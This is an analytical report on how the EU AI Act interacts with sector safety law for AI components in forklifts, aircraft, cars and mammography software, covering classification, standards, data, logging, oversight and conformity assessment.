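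In October 2026 the Commission published four chapters of its guide to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts, and its expert group approved them on 5 November. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the chapter on AI safety functions was left out because the drafting group had not yet agreed on it. The Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer whose forklift goes on sale that month will have settled its design long before any official guidance on AI safety functions appears.

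The argument for moving machinery to Section B is a separate one about duplication. According to the recital that explains the move, applying both laws "might lead to overlaps". EUROGIP adds that a manufacturer should now avoid having the AI component assessed separately before the whole machine is assessed under machinery law. But the AI Act already allowed a single procedure for Section A products, so the move saves less work than that suggests. Ståhl and Romani also note that the Act had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork.

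The two laws overlapped in places. Both require manufacturers to keep logs, for example, one for at least six months and the other for at least a year. A manufacturer could satisfy both by keeping the logs for a year, so this overlap is a nuisance rather than a conflict. One rulebook is easier to follow than two, which is a fair argument for the transfer as long as the rulebook is complete.

The transfer doesn't fully achieve even that, because Article 6(1) of the AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, only the Act's definition of "safety component" counts for this purpose. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition, which covers only components sold separately, so a forklift manufacturer will have to work with both definitions.

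### Does a trained network evolve by itself?

The manufacturer's duties depend heavily on two entries in Annex I, Part A of the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises Part A as a list of six categories that always need third-party assessment. One of the two entries covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machinery with such systems built in, though the notified body then assesses only those systems.

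Most detectors built with machine learning do not keep learning in use. The manufacturer trains the network, freezes its parameters and installs the same copy in every forklift. The industry wanted to know whether such a network is "self-evolving".

The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the phrase broadly, to cover any system that learned its behaviour, whether before or after sale. Intertek earns money from testing machines, so it benefits from this reading, but there are good arguments for it. The Regulation's recitals justify outside assessment by features such as opacity and dependence on data, and a network is no easier to inspect once its values are fixed. Also, few manufacturers would let an emergency brake keep learning unsupervised in a customer's warehouse, so if the entries covered only systems that do, they would apply to almost nothing.

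However, the wording favours the narrow reading. A network whose values never change does not evolve, and if the phrase were meant to cover every trained system, "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough without "self-evolving". The drafting history also supports the narrow reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered AI systems that ensure safety functions in general, but Parliament and the Council replaced that with the present phrase. A court could still adopt the broad reading because of the Regulation's purpose, but a manufacturer would not be unreasonable to adopt the narrow one.

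The answer matters because a safety component is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product law requires third-party assessment. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation does not list ordinary forklifts, but Part B of that annex does list separately sold devices that detect the presence of people. Manufacturers of Part B products can avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards in full, though the AI remains high-risk. The results for the same detector are as follows.

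| Detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, built by the forklift manufacturer into its own trucks | No notified body, not high-risk | Notified body, high-risk |
| Fixed network, sold separately as a device for detecting people | Notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything, high-risk | Notified body, high-risk |
| Network that goes on learning in use | Notified body, high-risk | Notified body, high-risk |

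The top row shows the biggest potential gap in the forklift case. The delegated acts will add requirements only for high-risk systems. On the narrow reading, a supplier that sells a detector to a forklift manufacturer would have to meet all of these requirements, but a manufacturer that develops an identical detector itself would not have to meet any. This would be true even if the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements in full and on time. The transfer to Section B did not cause this gap, since the same test for high-risk systems applied before.

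The Commission could resolve most of the problem in the missing chapter of its guide, although the guide will not be binding. It could also amend Annex I so that the duties no longer depend on who built the detector. Until then, a cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body anyway. This would not necessarily mean repeating the whole assessment, because according to the April minutes, a machine with a valid certificate under the old directive can get a supplementary certificate covering only AI, only cybersecurity or both.

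### Is a missed person a failure?

The other boundary question is whether a detection system that misses a worker when nothing is broken has had a "failure or malfunctioning" under the AI Act's definition of a safety component.

The question hardly matters for an emergency brake, because its intended purpose is to prevent injury, which is enough to make it a safety component. The draft guidelines describe a similar case, a vision system that detects people near a robot and stops or slows it. Ståhl and Romani worry that a narrower definition of safety component could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The July 2026 amendment has not had that effect on a brake that the manufacturer presents as a safety feature.

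It matters more when the manufacturer presents the system as something else, such as software that plans efficient routes and also slows the truck near people. As described earlier, the draft guidelines count false negatives as failures, and one of their agricultural examples is even closer to the forklift. In that example, an AI system that controls a crop sprayer to reduce chemical use can endanger people by "not adequately accounting for the presence of nearby persons", even if nothing in the sprayer breaks.

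The guidelines define endangerment as an increase in hazard. A missed detection can meet this definition because a driver who has come to expect automatic slowing may approach a corner faster. The guidelines also list preventing "a protective response" as an example of endangerment. A manufacturer could still object that a forklift whose assistance system misses a worker is no more dangerous than one with no such system, but this assumes that drivers behave the same way with and without the system.

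The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Manufacturers would benefit from checking whether the sprayer example is still in the final version.

### What the functional safety standards cover

Machinery engineers were using standards for safety functions long before forklifts had neural networks. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from which ISO 26262 was adapted, grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems and grades them by performance level, from a to e. To apply either standard, engineers estimate how often hardware will fail dangerously and use controlled development methods to keep mistakes out of the software.

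The grades are easy to misread for a learned detector because the hardware calculation does not include people the detector misses when nothing is broken. Suppose the risk assessment calls for performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the manufacturer shows that the camera, the processor and the brake circuit meet this limit. If someone steps in front of the forklift once every ten hours and the detector misses one person in 1,000, it misses someone every 10,000 hours on average. That is 100 times the level d limit, so workers are still in danger even though the grade is correct for the hardware.

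Testing the detector to the same level would take a long time. If the forklift encounters a person once every ten hours, one miss per million hours means one miss in 100,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 encounters without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is no higher than that.

In a table of software techniques, IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This recommendation doesn't cover recognising people, which is a different task, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in safety functions. The larger obstacle is that IEC 61508, like ISO 26262, calls for a full specification and software that reviewers can read.

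ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) was written for this problem. IBF Solutions describes it as the first basis for developing and controlling AI-based safety functions. It sorts uses of AI by how much influence they have over safety, from systems that make safety decisions themselves to systems kept fully separate from the safety function. It also divides AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can apply existing functional safety standards.
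- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties that the system needs and find other methods of showing that it has them.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is enough.

The forklift's detector makes safety decisions itself and would probably belong to Class II. One remedy in the report is to supervise the AI with a conventional function. In a forklift, this could be a laser scanner that stops the truck for any obstacle. But a forklift regularly drives up to pallets and shelves, and a scanner that braked for all of them would make it useless, which is why the manufacturer needs AI to tell workers from pallets. The manufacturer could still use the scanner to limit speed whenever something is close, which would give the driver more time to react if the detector misses someone.

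ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn this material into requirements, with guidance and worked examples in separate parts. Machinery committees are also revising ISO 12100, the basic standard on risk assessment, and IBF Solutions says the draft covers AI that develops in unintended ways. That would not help with a network that never changes but whose training data included no workers crouching behind boxes.

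None of these documents gives a forklift manufacturer a legal presumption of conformity for AI, since EUROGIP found no harmonised machinery standard on the subject in August 2026. The manufacturer still has a general duty to prevent hazardous situations, and has to work out for itself how many workers the system can fail to detect under that duty. Before buying the truck, a customer can ask for the figure and the conditions in which the manufacturer measured it.

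## Aircraft and cars: AI Act requirements carried over through sector rules

Aircraft and cars have been in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I since 2024, two years longer than machinery. The European Commission has to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes the safety rules for each sector. A neural network that helps land an airliner will therefore have to meet only the requirements of the Act that the Commission puts into aviation law.

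### What "taken into account" means

Article 2(2) of the AI Act, which the European Union reworded in July 2026, exempts Section B products from most of the Act. The only provisions that apply to them directly are the classification rule, Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision, also apply, but only once the sector's own law includes the Act's requirements.

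Article 108 of the AI Act amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic EU law on aviation safety. Under the amendment, when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". These are Articles 8 to 15, which cover topics from risk management to cybersecurity.

In 2024 the legislators added this sentence to the Commission's powers over airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but missed several other areas. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 adds it to Articles 27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53 of the aviation law, which concern aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

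This duty falls on the Commission, so a manufacturer cannot breach it. If someone challenged an aviation rule in court, the Commission would probably have to show only that it had considered the Act's requirements, not that it had matched them. The duty has no deadline, whereas the machinery delegated acts must apply by August 2028.

The aviation list also omits the articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring and incidents that the machinery acts must reflect. Aviation law has its own version of most of them, so the omission matters less. For example, it requires organisations to report serious occurrences within 72 hours, while the AI Act usually allows 15 days.

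The aviation wording is broader in one respect because it covers any AI system that is a safety component, whether or not the product needs third-party assessment. It therefore avoids the gap that may exempt a forklift manufacturer's own detector.

### A network that keeps an airliner on the runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical component that shows why aviation needs new rules. Engineers at GE companies wrote the report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway after touchdown. Neural networks use the images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot uses those estimates to steer. The system could be a backup if the pilots were incapacitated,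 as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

The report assumes that the system needs design assurance level (DAL) A. This is the strictest of five levels and applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

Aircraft software normally has to follow DO-178C, a standard that depends on tracing code to requirements:

1. Engineers write requirements for the software, such as "report the distance from the centre line to within half a metre".
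2. They break these down until each one is detailed enough to program.
3. They write the code and record which requirement each part fulfils.
4. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run.

Code that no test reaches is a warning sign that either someone forgot to write a requirement or the program can do something nobody asked for.

Aviation relies on this kind of evidence because testing alone cannot show that software is reliable enough. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which means less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying.

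Tracing reveals very little about a neural network. Each layer of a typical network performs a calculation like this:

*output = max(0, weights × input + bias)*

A short program can repeat this calculation for every layer. Engineers can trace each line to a requirement such as "multiply the input by the weights", and processing a single photograph will run nearly all the code. The coverage report would look perfect even if the weights had been trained for an unrelated task. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which may number in the millions, and engineers cannot match individual weights to the half-metre requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that learned behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

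Another obstacle is that teams train a network, test it and train it again, while DO-178C calls for documents at fixed stages, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out. The paper also cites a review which found that no single method of certifying machine learning is enough at every level of criticality. Formal verification, for example, uses mathematics to prove that a system always has some property. It can work for a small collision-avoidance network whose inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. Engineers could try to prove that the network never advises a turn towards an aircraft close by on the left. They cannot do the same for a network that processes images from a runway camera, because nobody can define a runway in pixels, just as nobody can define a pedestrian that way.

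### What ED-324 would offer instead

The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States have been working since 2019 on a joint alternative, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators are expected to accept it as a way of complying with the coming AI rules.

Engineers often draw software development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. ED-324 joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, the team designs and validates the learned model. In the second, the team implements the model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies the result, using DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, extensively.

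This division makes good use of the older standards. The trained model specifies exactly what the flight computer should calculate, so engineers can trace the code to it and check that the outputs match. Judging whether the model itself is good is harder, and engineers have to do that in the first V, mostly with evidence about data and performance.

The amount of evidence needed could be very large. EASA's existing guidance calls for proof that there are no safety gaps within the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work), according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). One method EASA suggests is to divide the conditions into small blocks and check the data and the model's stability in each. Suppose ten conditions matter to the runway network, including speed, rain, the angle of the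 sun and wear on the markings, and engineers divide each into five ranges. That makes 5¹⁰ blocks, or nearly ten million. Many would be impossible or irrelevant, but someone would have to justify leaving them out.

ED-324 is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

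The version presented in 2025 covers only supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, and only models that do not change in use. It applies only up to DAL C, two levels below that of the runway system. It does not cover security or human factors, but EUROCAE plans separate reports on both by the end of the year. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, should follow by mid-2027.

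Paul and colleagues propose a different approach for DAL A, based on three "overarching properties" that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to certification. The applicant must argue that the system's defined behaviour is what its users need (intent), that the system behaves that way in foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Innocuity looks the hardest to show for a neural network, because nobody can list everything it has learned.

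The argument can cite the rest of the aircraft as evidence, such as the use of three cameras instead of one. But if the networks behind all three were trained on the same photographs, a runway with unusual markings could mislead them all. Paul and colleagues call their results promising and say the method needs more work. The FAA has not adopted it as policy.

### What EASA's proposal carries over

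EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, the same part the Commission has to take into account. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not published it by September.

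EASA sorts AI by its relationship with the people who use it:

- **Level 0** processes information without taking part in decisions.
- **Level 1** assists people, for example by suggesting a route.
- **Level 2** makes some decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3** operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unusually detailed summary on the drone trade blog 120magl. The table below combines that summary with EASA's own description of its framework. The last column is an interpretation.

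| AI Act requirement | EASA's version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Grade each hazard by severity and likelihood, then set an assurance level from AL2 to AL6 | Adapted to the way aviation already assesses safety |
| Article 10, data | Control the collection, selection and labelling of data, and show that they are representative | Carried over |
| Article 11, documentation | Document the processes and the evidence of compliance | Carried over |
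| Article 12, automatic logs | Keep compliance records and monitor performance in use | Unclear whether the system itself must log events |
| Article 13, transparency | Give users explanations that suit their task | Carried over |
| Article 14, human oversight | Define a workable human role, with training, alerts and override | Carried over for Levels 1 and 2 |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test performance and robustness, and monitor for cyber threats | Largely carried over |

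EASA also has to deal with fundamental rights, which aviation safety rules were not written to protect. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links the agency's objective on unfair bias to the data rules in Article 10 of the AI Act. EASA also lists the risk that staff will lose skills by relying on AI, a risk that Articles 8 to 15 do not mention. The sector rules could therefore require more than the Act in places.

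According to 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in use, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact. Hybrid AI combines learned and hand-written reasoning. The runway system is excluded however it is designed. If no human can intervene, it is Level 3. If a pilot can override it, it is Level 2, but its failure could still be catastrophic, assuming DAL A.

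Despite these exclusions, airlines cannot freely install the system, because an aircraft needs approval before it can carry passengers. An applicant without an accepted way to show that the network is safe would have to agree on one with the authority or leave the network out. The immediate effect of the gap is to keep the most dangerous uses of AI out of service.

EASA has begun to fill this gap with a proposed new issue of its AI concept paper, published in June 2026, which extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. EASA says these systems allow operations in which the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present". Pilots may resist, as the European Cockpit Association, which represents them, has already objected to black-box systems, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

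### Cars can win approval without AI rules

In the EU, an authority approves a type of car after testing and auditing it, and the manufacturer can then sell cars that match that type. Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act add the "taken into account" sentence to the two main laws behind this system, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 on vehicle approval and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 on vehicle safety. The July 2026 amendment extended the sentence in aviation law but did not change either vehicle law.

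Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles on fixed routes. The Commission adopted it in August 2022, almost two years before the AI Act became law, so the original text could not have included the Act's requirements. Later amendments on AI safety components have to take those requirements into account, but it is not clear that any of the requirements have been added to the car rules yet.

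The Regulation requires the manufacturer to analyse hazards, test the driving system in a range of traffic scenarios, submit its safety management to an audit and report on safety once the vehicles are in use. It gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. But these requirements mainly concern how the whole vehicle behaves, and the Regulation has no detailed counterpart to the AI Act's rules on training data. Poor data would be discovered only if a test or an auditor happened to expose the resulting weakness.

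Many other car rules come from WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, whose members include countries outside the EU. These include UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and Regulation 171 on driver assistance that needs constant supervision. The "taken into account" sentence does not bind WP.29, so the EU can apply a UN rule to a learned component even though the rule's drafters did not have to consider the AI Act.

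A proposal to WP.29 for guidance on AI in vehicle safety systems, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, states that manufacturers already present approval authorities with vehicles containing safety-critical AI, but the authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". In March 2025 the United Kingdom, also speaking for Germany, proposed a working group on AI. The proposal also warns that general AI laws may not suit the car industry. That concern is reasonable, but guidance would leave authorities without a requirement to enforce.

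In the meantime, a driver-assistance network must pass tests of the car's behavior. In the UN Regulation 152 test for automatic emergency braking, the car approaches a soft pedestrian dummy crossing its path in good light. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer of a system that steers and controls speed must show that the system monitors the driver and gives a warning if the driver stops paying attention. The manufacturer must also explain its safety measures to the authority and report safety-critical events after sale. Separate UN rules cover cybersecurity and software updates.

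A detector could pass the dummy tests and still miss wheelchair users at dusk. Evidence about such cases comes mostly from applying the voluntary ISO standards, and a carmaker can get approval without following them. The lack of AI rules is therefore more dangerous for cars than for aircraft.

### Where the protection is weaker

The two sectors differ most clearly on data quality. If EASA adopts its proposal, aviation could have stricter data rules than the AI Act, which requires representative data but not proof that the data covers every part of the operating domain. The car rules have no comparable requirement, so a carmaker's duty to check its training data depends largely on contracts and on how thorough the auditor is.

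Logging is a potential weakness in both sectors. 120magl treats EASA's documentation rules as the counterpart of Article 12, but a file on how engineers trained a network does not show what the network detected during a landing. Flight recorders would help investigators, but they need to hold only about the last 25 hours of flight data and might not store the network's inputs. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is in Article 19, which the Commission does not have to take into account for aviation. In cars, the recorder required by UN Regulation 157 stores events such as the system's activation and its requests for the driver to take over. These records help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why a detector missed someone.

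Human oversight is harder to judge. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. EASA's approach to Levels 1 and 2 is at least as careful, since it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". But Level 3 aircraft systems may have no human present, and Regulation 2022/1426 requires a remote operator only if the vehicle's safety concept depends on one. Because Article 14 need only be "taken into account", the Commission can allow such systems even where the article, applied directly, might not.

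That flexibility may sometimes be justified. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot oversee a landing, and an automatic system could save everyone on board. In such cases, the sector rules should require a substitute for human oversight, such as an independent system that can detect a bad estimate and stop the aircraft safely.

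## An AI imaging device in the EU: medical device law and the AI Act together

Medical devices are still in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so from 2 August 2028 their manufacturers will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. They must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or, for laboratory tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). For example, the MDR and the AI Act will both apply to software that looks for cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays). The software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

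If the software misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and treatment may start a year or two late. If it marks healthy tissue, the woman may have a biopsy she didn't need. Both errors can happen even when the software works as designed.

The main official guide to applying the two laws together is MDCG 2025-6, a set of 36 questions and answers. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, issued it jointly with the EU's AI Board in June 2025 (MDCG, 2025). The guidance is not binding, and the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act have made some of its answers out of date.

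### Why the software is high-risk

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The mammography software is therefore probably class IIb, though someone could argue for class III.

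As MDCG explains, this class determines whether the AI is high-risk, and the AI Act never changes the class.

| Software | Notified body needed under the MDR? | High-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, without a measuring function | No | No |
| Class I, with a measuring function | Yes | Yes |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Made and used within one health institution | No | No |

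### The duties side by side

MDCG presents the two laws as complementary almost throughout. The last column below gives an independent reading, with more duplication and one likely source of conflict.

| Duty | MDR | AI Act | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Reduce risks to health and safety throughout the product's life | Do the same, and cover fundamental rights | Duplicate for health, complementary for rights |
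| Data | Clinical data must represent the intended patients | Training, validation and test data must be representative and checked for bias | Complementary |
| Clinical evidence | Show that the device is safe, performs as claimed and benefits patients | Test accuracy and robustness | Complementary |
| Quality system | Run one for the whole device | Run one for the AI, covering at least 13 aspects | Mostly duplicate |
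| Logging | Make each device traceable through the supply chain | Record events automatically while the system runs | Complementary |
| Human oversight | Reduce the risk of errors by users | Let people understand the system and override it | Complementary |
| Changes after release | Get approval for changes that could affect safety or performance | Get a new assessment after a "substantial modification" | Potentially conflicting |
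| Incident reports | Report serious harm to health | Report breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Complementary |

Duplicated duties are the easiest to handle. The manufacturer already has a risk file with an entry for missed tumours, and Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets it add the AI analysis to that file. It can also add the AI Act's data and record-keeping requirements to its existing quality system. But it cannot use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

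The MDR focuses mainly on data showing how well the finished device performs, so a manufacturer could run an excellent clinical study without anyone examining the scans that trained the network. Article 10 of the AI Act requires that examination. MDCG wants the data to reflect the intended patients' age, sex, race, ethnicity, location and medical condition, and wants manufacturers to identify groups for whom the model may underperform.

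The MDR is stricter than the AI Act on clinical evidence. The manufacturer must show that what the software detects is medically meaningful, that the software processes scans correctly, and that its output is useful for the intended patients. A network that excels at finding tiny tumours that would never have caused symptoms could do well on an accuracy test and still harm women through unnecessary treatment. The AI Act requires suitable accuracy but has no separate test of clinical benefit.

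The AI Act's logging requirements add to what the MDR provides. If a woman learns in 2030 that she has breast cancer, the MDR's traceability rules help to establish which version of the software her hospital used in 2028, and a log could show what the software marked on her scan. But the AI Act requires hospitals and manufacturers to keep logs for only six months unless other law demands more, and European screening programmes usually invite women every two or three years. The hospital may therefore have deleted the log by the time a missed cancer is discovered. Manufacturers and hospitals should keep the software's output at least until the next screening round.

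Human oversight of this product is difficult because the radiologist who makes the decision can come to rely on software that is usually right. Article 14 of the AI Act names this tendency, and the MDR covers it more generally through rules on usability. Under the MDR the "user" is the radiologist, whereas the AI Act's "deployer" is normally the hospital, so a warning in the manual may reach one and not the other. Oversight could even be dangerous in surgery, where MDCG advises that a highly autonomous robot should not allow a person to intervene at a critical point if this would leave the patient at risk.

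### When does retraining need a new assessment?

If the manufacturer retrains the network every year on new scans and releases the result as a fixed update, the AI Act requires a new assessment only when the update is a substantial modification. This is roughly a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the original assessment covered a plan for annual retraining, an update that follows the plan should not need a new assessment.

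The MDR has its own test for changes to a certified device, based on their effect on safety and performance. MDCG advises that changes planned under the AI Act should not count as changes under the MDR either. But this advice concerns systems that continue to learn after release, and the manufacturer trains the mammography network only in-house. A notified body could therefore accept the update under the AI Act and still require approval under the MDR. The industry association MedTech Europe (2025) asked for clearer terms for this reason. The manufacturer can satisfy both laws by always seeking approval, but women then wait longer for a better detector.

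For older products, MDCG advised in 2025 that the AI Act's start date applied separately to each unit of a device. The European Union reversed this in July 2026, so existing device models are now exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives the manufacturer a reason not to retrain an old network on a wider range of patients, because the improvement could make the device subject to the whole Act.

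Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. Many European hospitals are public, but the provision does not specify whether they count as public authorities. If they do, the exemption for old mammography software intended for them will end on that date.

### Why incident reports are limited to fundamental rights

The AI Act normally requires providers to report deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits this duty to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

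This is because the MDR already has a reporting system for harm to health, with similar deadlines. Otherwise, if a patient died because of a faulty device, the manufacturer would have to report the death twice, possibly to two authorities that might investigate separately. The MDR has no equivalent system for discrimination, so manufacturers must still report it under the AI Act. The law firm Freshfields notes that an authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must inform the bodies that protect them.

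The division makes sense but leaves two problems. First, the MDR defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a deterioration in performance. If the manufacturer states that the software finds 90 per cent of cancers, it could argue that a missed cancer is among the expected 10 per cent and therefore not an incident. The AI Act's broader duty to report harm to health might have covered such cases, but it no longer applies to devices.

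The second problem is that discrimination rarely shows up in a single case. A hospital that learns of one missed cancer in a Black patient cannot tell whether the software performs worse for Black women generally. Someone has to combine cases from many hospitals and then decide whether any difference in performance breaks equality law, a question that a device company's safety staff may not be equipped to answer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but warnings about discrimination by medical software will probably come late.

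### One assessment by one notified body

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body that checks the software under the Medical Device Regulation also checks it against the AI Act. For the AI Act check, it can demand full access to the training, validation and test data, and run its own tests if the manufacturer's are unconvincing. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the network before applying again. In July 2026, the European Union added requirements for the notified body to assess the AI quality system and carry out follow-up audits.

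According to MDCG, the MDR's sampling rules still apply, so an outsider may not examine every high-risk network before it goes on sale. Before certifying class IIb devices, a notified body must assess the technical documentation of at least one representative device in each generic group. A company with three mammography products in one group could therefore get its certificate after the notified body has assessed the documentation for only one.

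Notified bodies also need staff who understand AI. Those that already work under the MDR may assess AI for now without a separate designation under the AI Act, if national authorities have checked points such as their independence and competence. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. For the mammography software, the application would use one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images and video. A body can make a single application under both laws only if the device law provides for one.

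The high-risk duties start six months after that deadline, by which time the interim power may have ended. A recital in the European Union's amendment describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. Article 43(3) itself sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, and an article prevails over a recital. A manufacturer should still ask what its notified body plans to do if its application is pending in August 2028.

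### Which duties could the Commission switch off?

The delegated acts that the Commission must adopt under Article 2(13) by 2 August 2027 can limit a duplicated duty only under two conditions:

1. The product law gives equal or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights than the duty in question.
2. The limit does not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

The AI Act's quality system requirements are the most obvious ones for the Commission to limit. A manufacturer with a good quality system under the MDR already controls its design, testing, suppliers and complaints, so the Commission could limit the matching parts of Article 17 and keep those on data. It could also limit much of the technical documentation requirement, but not the logging requirement, because the MDR has no equivalent.

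The rules on training data are a harder case because a manufacturer might argue that the MDR's protection of health is enough to meet the first condition, which refers to health, safety "or" fundamental rights. The second condition should still prevent the manufacturer from dropping the search for discriminatory bias, since that would reduce the overall protection.

Article 2(13) covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use it to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26 or the rules on monitoring and incident reports. The manufacturer may not know the result by August 2027. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three, so an act adopted on the last day might not take effect until February 2028. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting AI requirements into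 existing files and systems, which may help the manufacturer sooner.

### Late standards

Missing AI standards can force a toy manufacturer to use a notified body, but the mammography software needs one anyway. Until standards define the terms technically, its manufacturer and the notified body must decide what the AI Act means by "sufficiently representative" data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. One notified body might accept a dataset in which 3 per cent of scans come from Black women because that matches the population. Another might reject it because those scans include too few cancers to measure accuracy for them. Manufacturers could then choose the more lenient body.

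The European Union cited the late standards as a reason for postponing the duties to August 2028. That date is fixed, so the duties will apply then even if the standards are late again.

The amended Article 40(2) also requires the Commission to request new standards to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and a product law together. These could be very useful to device makers, who already follow ISO 13485 on quality systems and ISO 14971 on risk management and would prefer not to keep separate procedures for AI. But under a recital, the joint standards should build on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited in the Official Journal. In October 2026, only one had been cited, on quality management. The joint standards are therefore likely to arrive last, and the law sets no deadline for them beyond "without undue delay".

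MedTech Europe prefers international standards to EU-only ones. A company that sells the same software in Europe, Japan and the United States has good reason to want this. But an international committee may have no interest in the EU's rules on fundamental rights.

### Should devices move to Section B?

All of this depends on devices staying in Section A, and EU institutions have been arguing about that for a year.

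| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR that would move devices to Section B |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament voted for the same move during the separate negotiations on the AI Act |
| May 2026 | Parliament and the Council agreed to keep devices in Section A |
| 3 December 2026 | Parliament's health committee voted on the revision of the MDR and IVDR |
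| 8 December 2026 | The Council adopted its position on the revision |

Parliament's March vote passed by a large majority, according to the trade publication Medical Device Network. MedTech Europe reports that Parliament wanted a single route to compliance for medical technology, but that the Council's preference for two parallel sets of requirements prevailed in May. The association immediately turned to the revision of the MDR and IVDR as its next chance to secure a single route.

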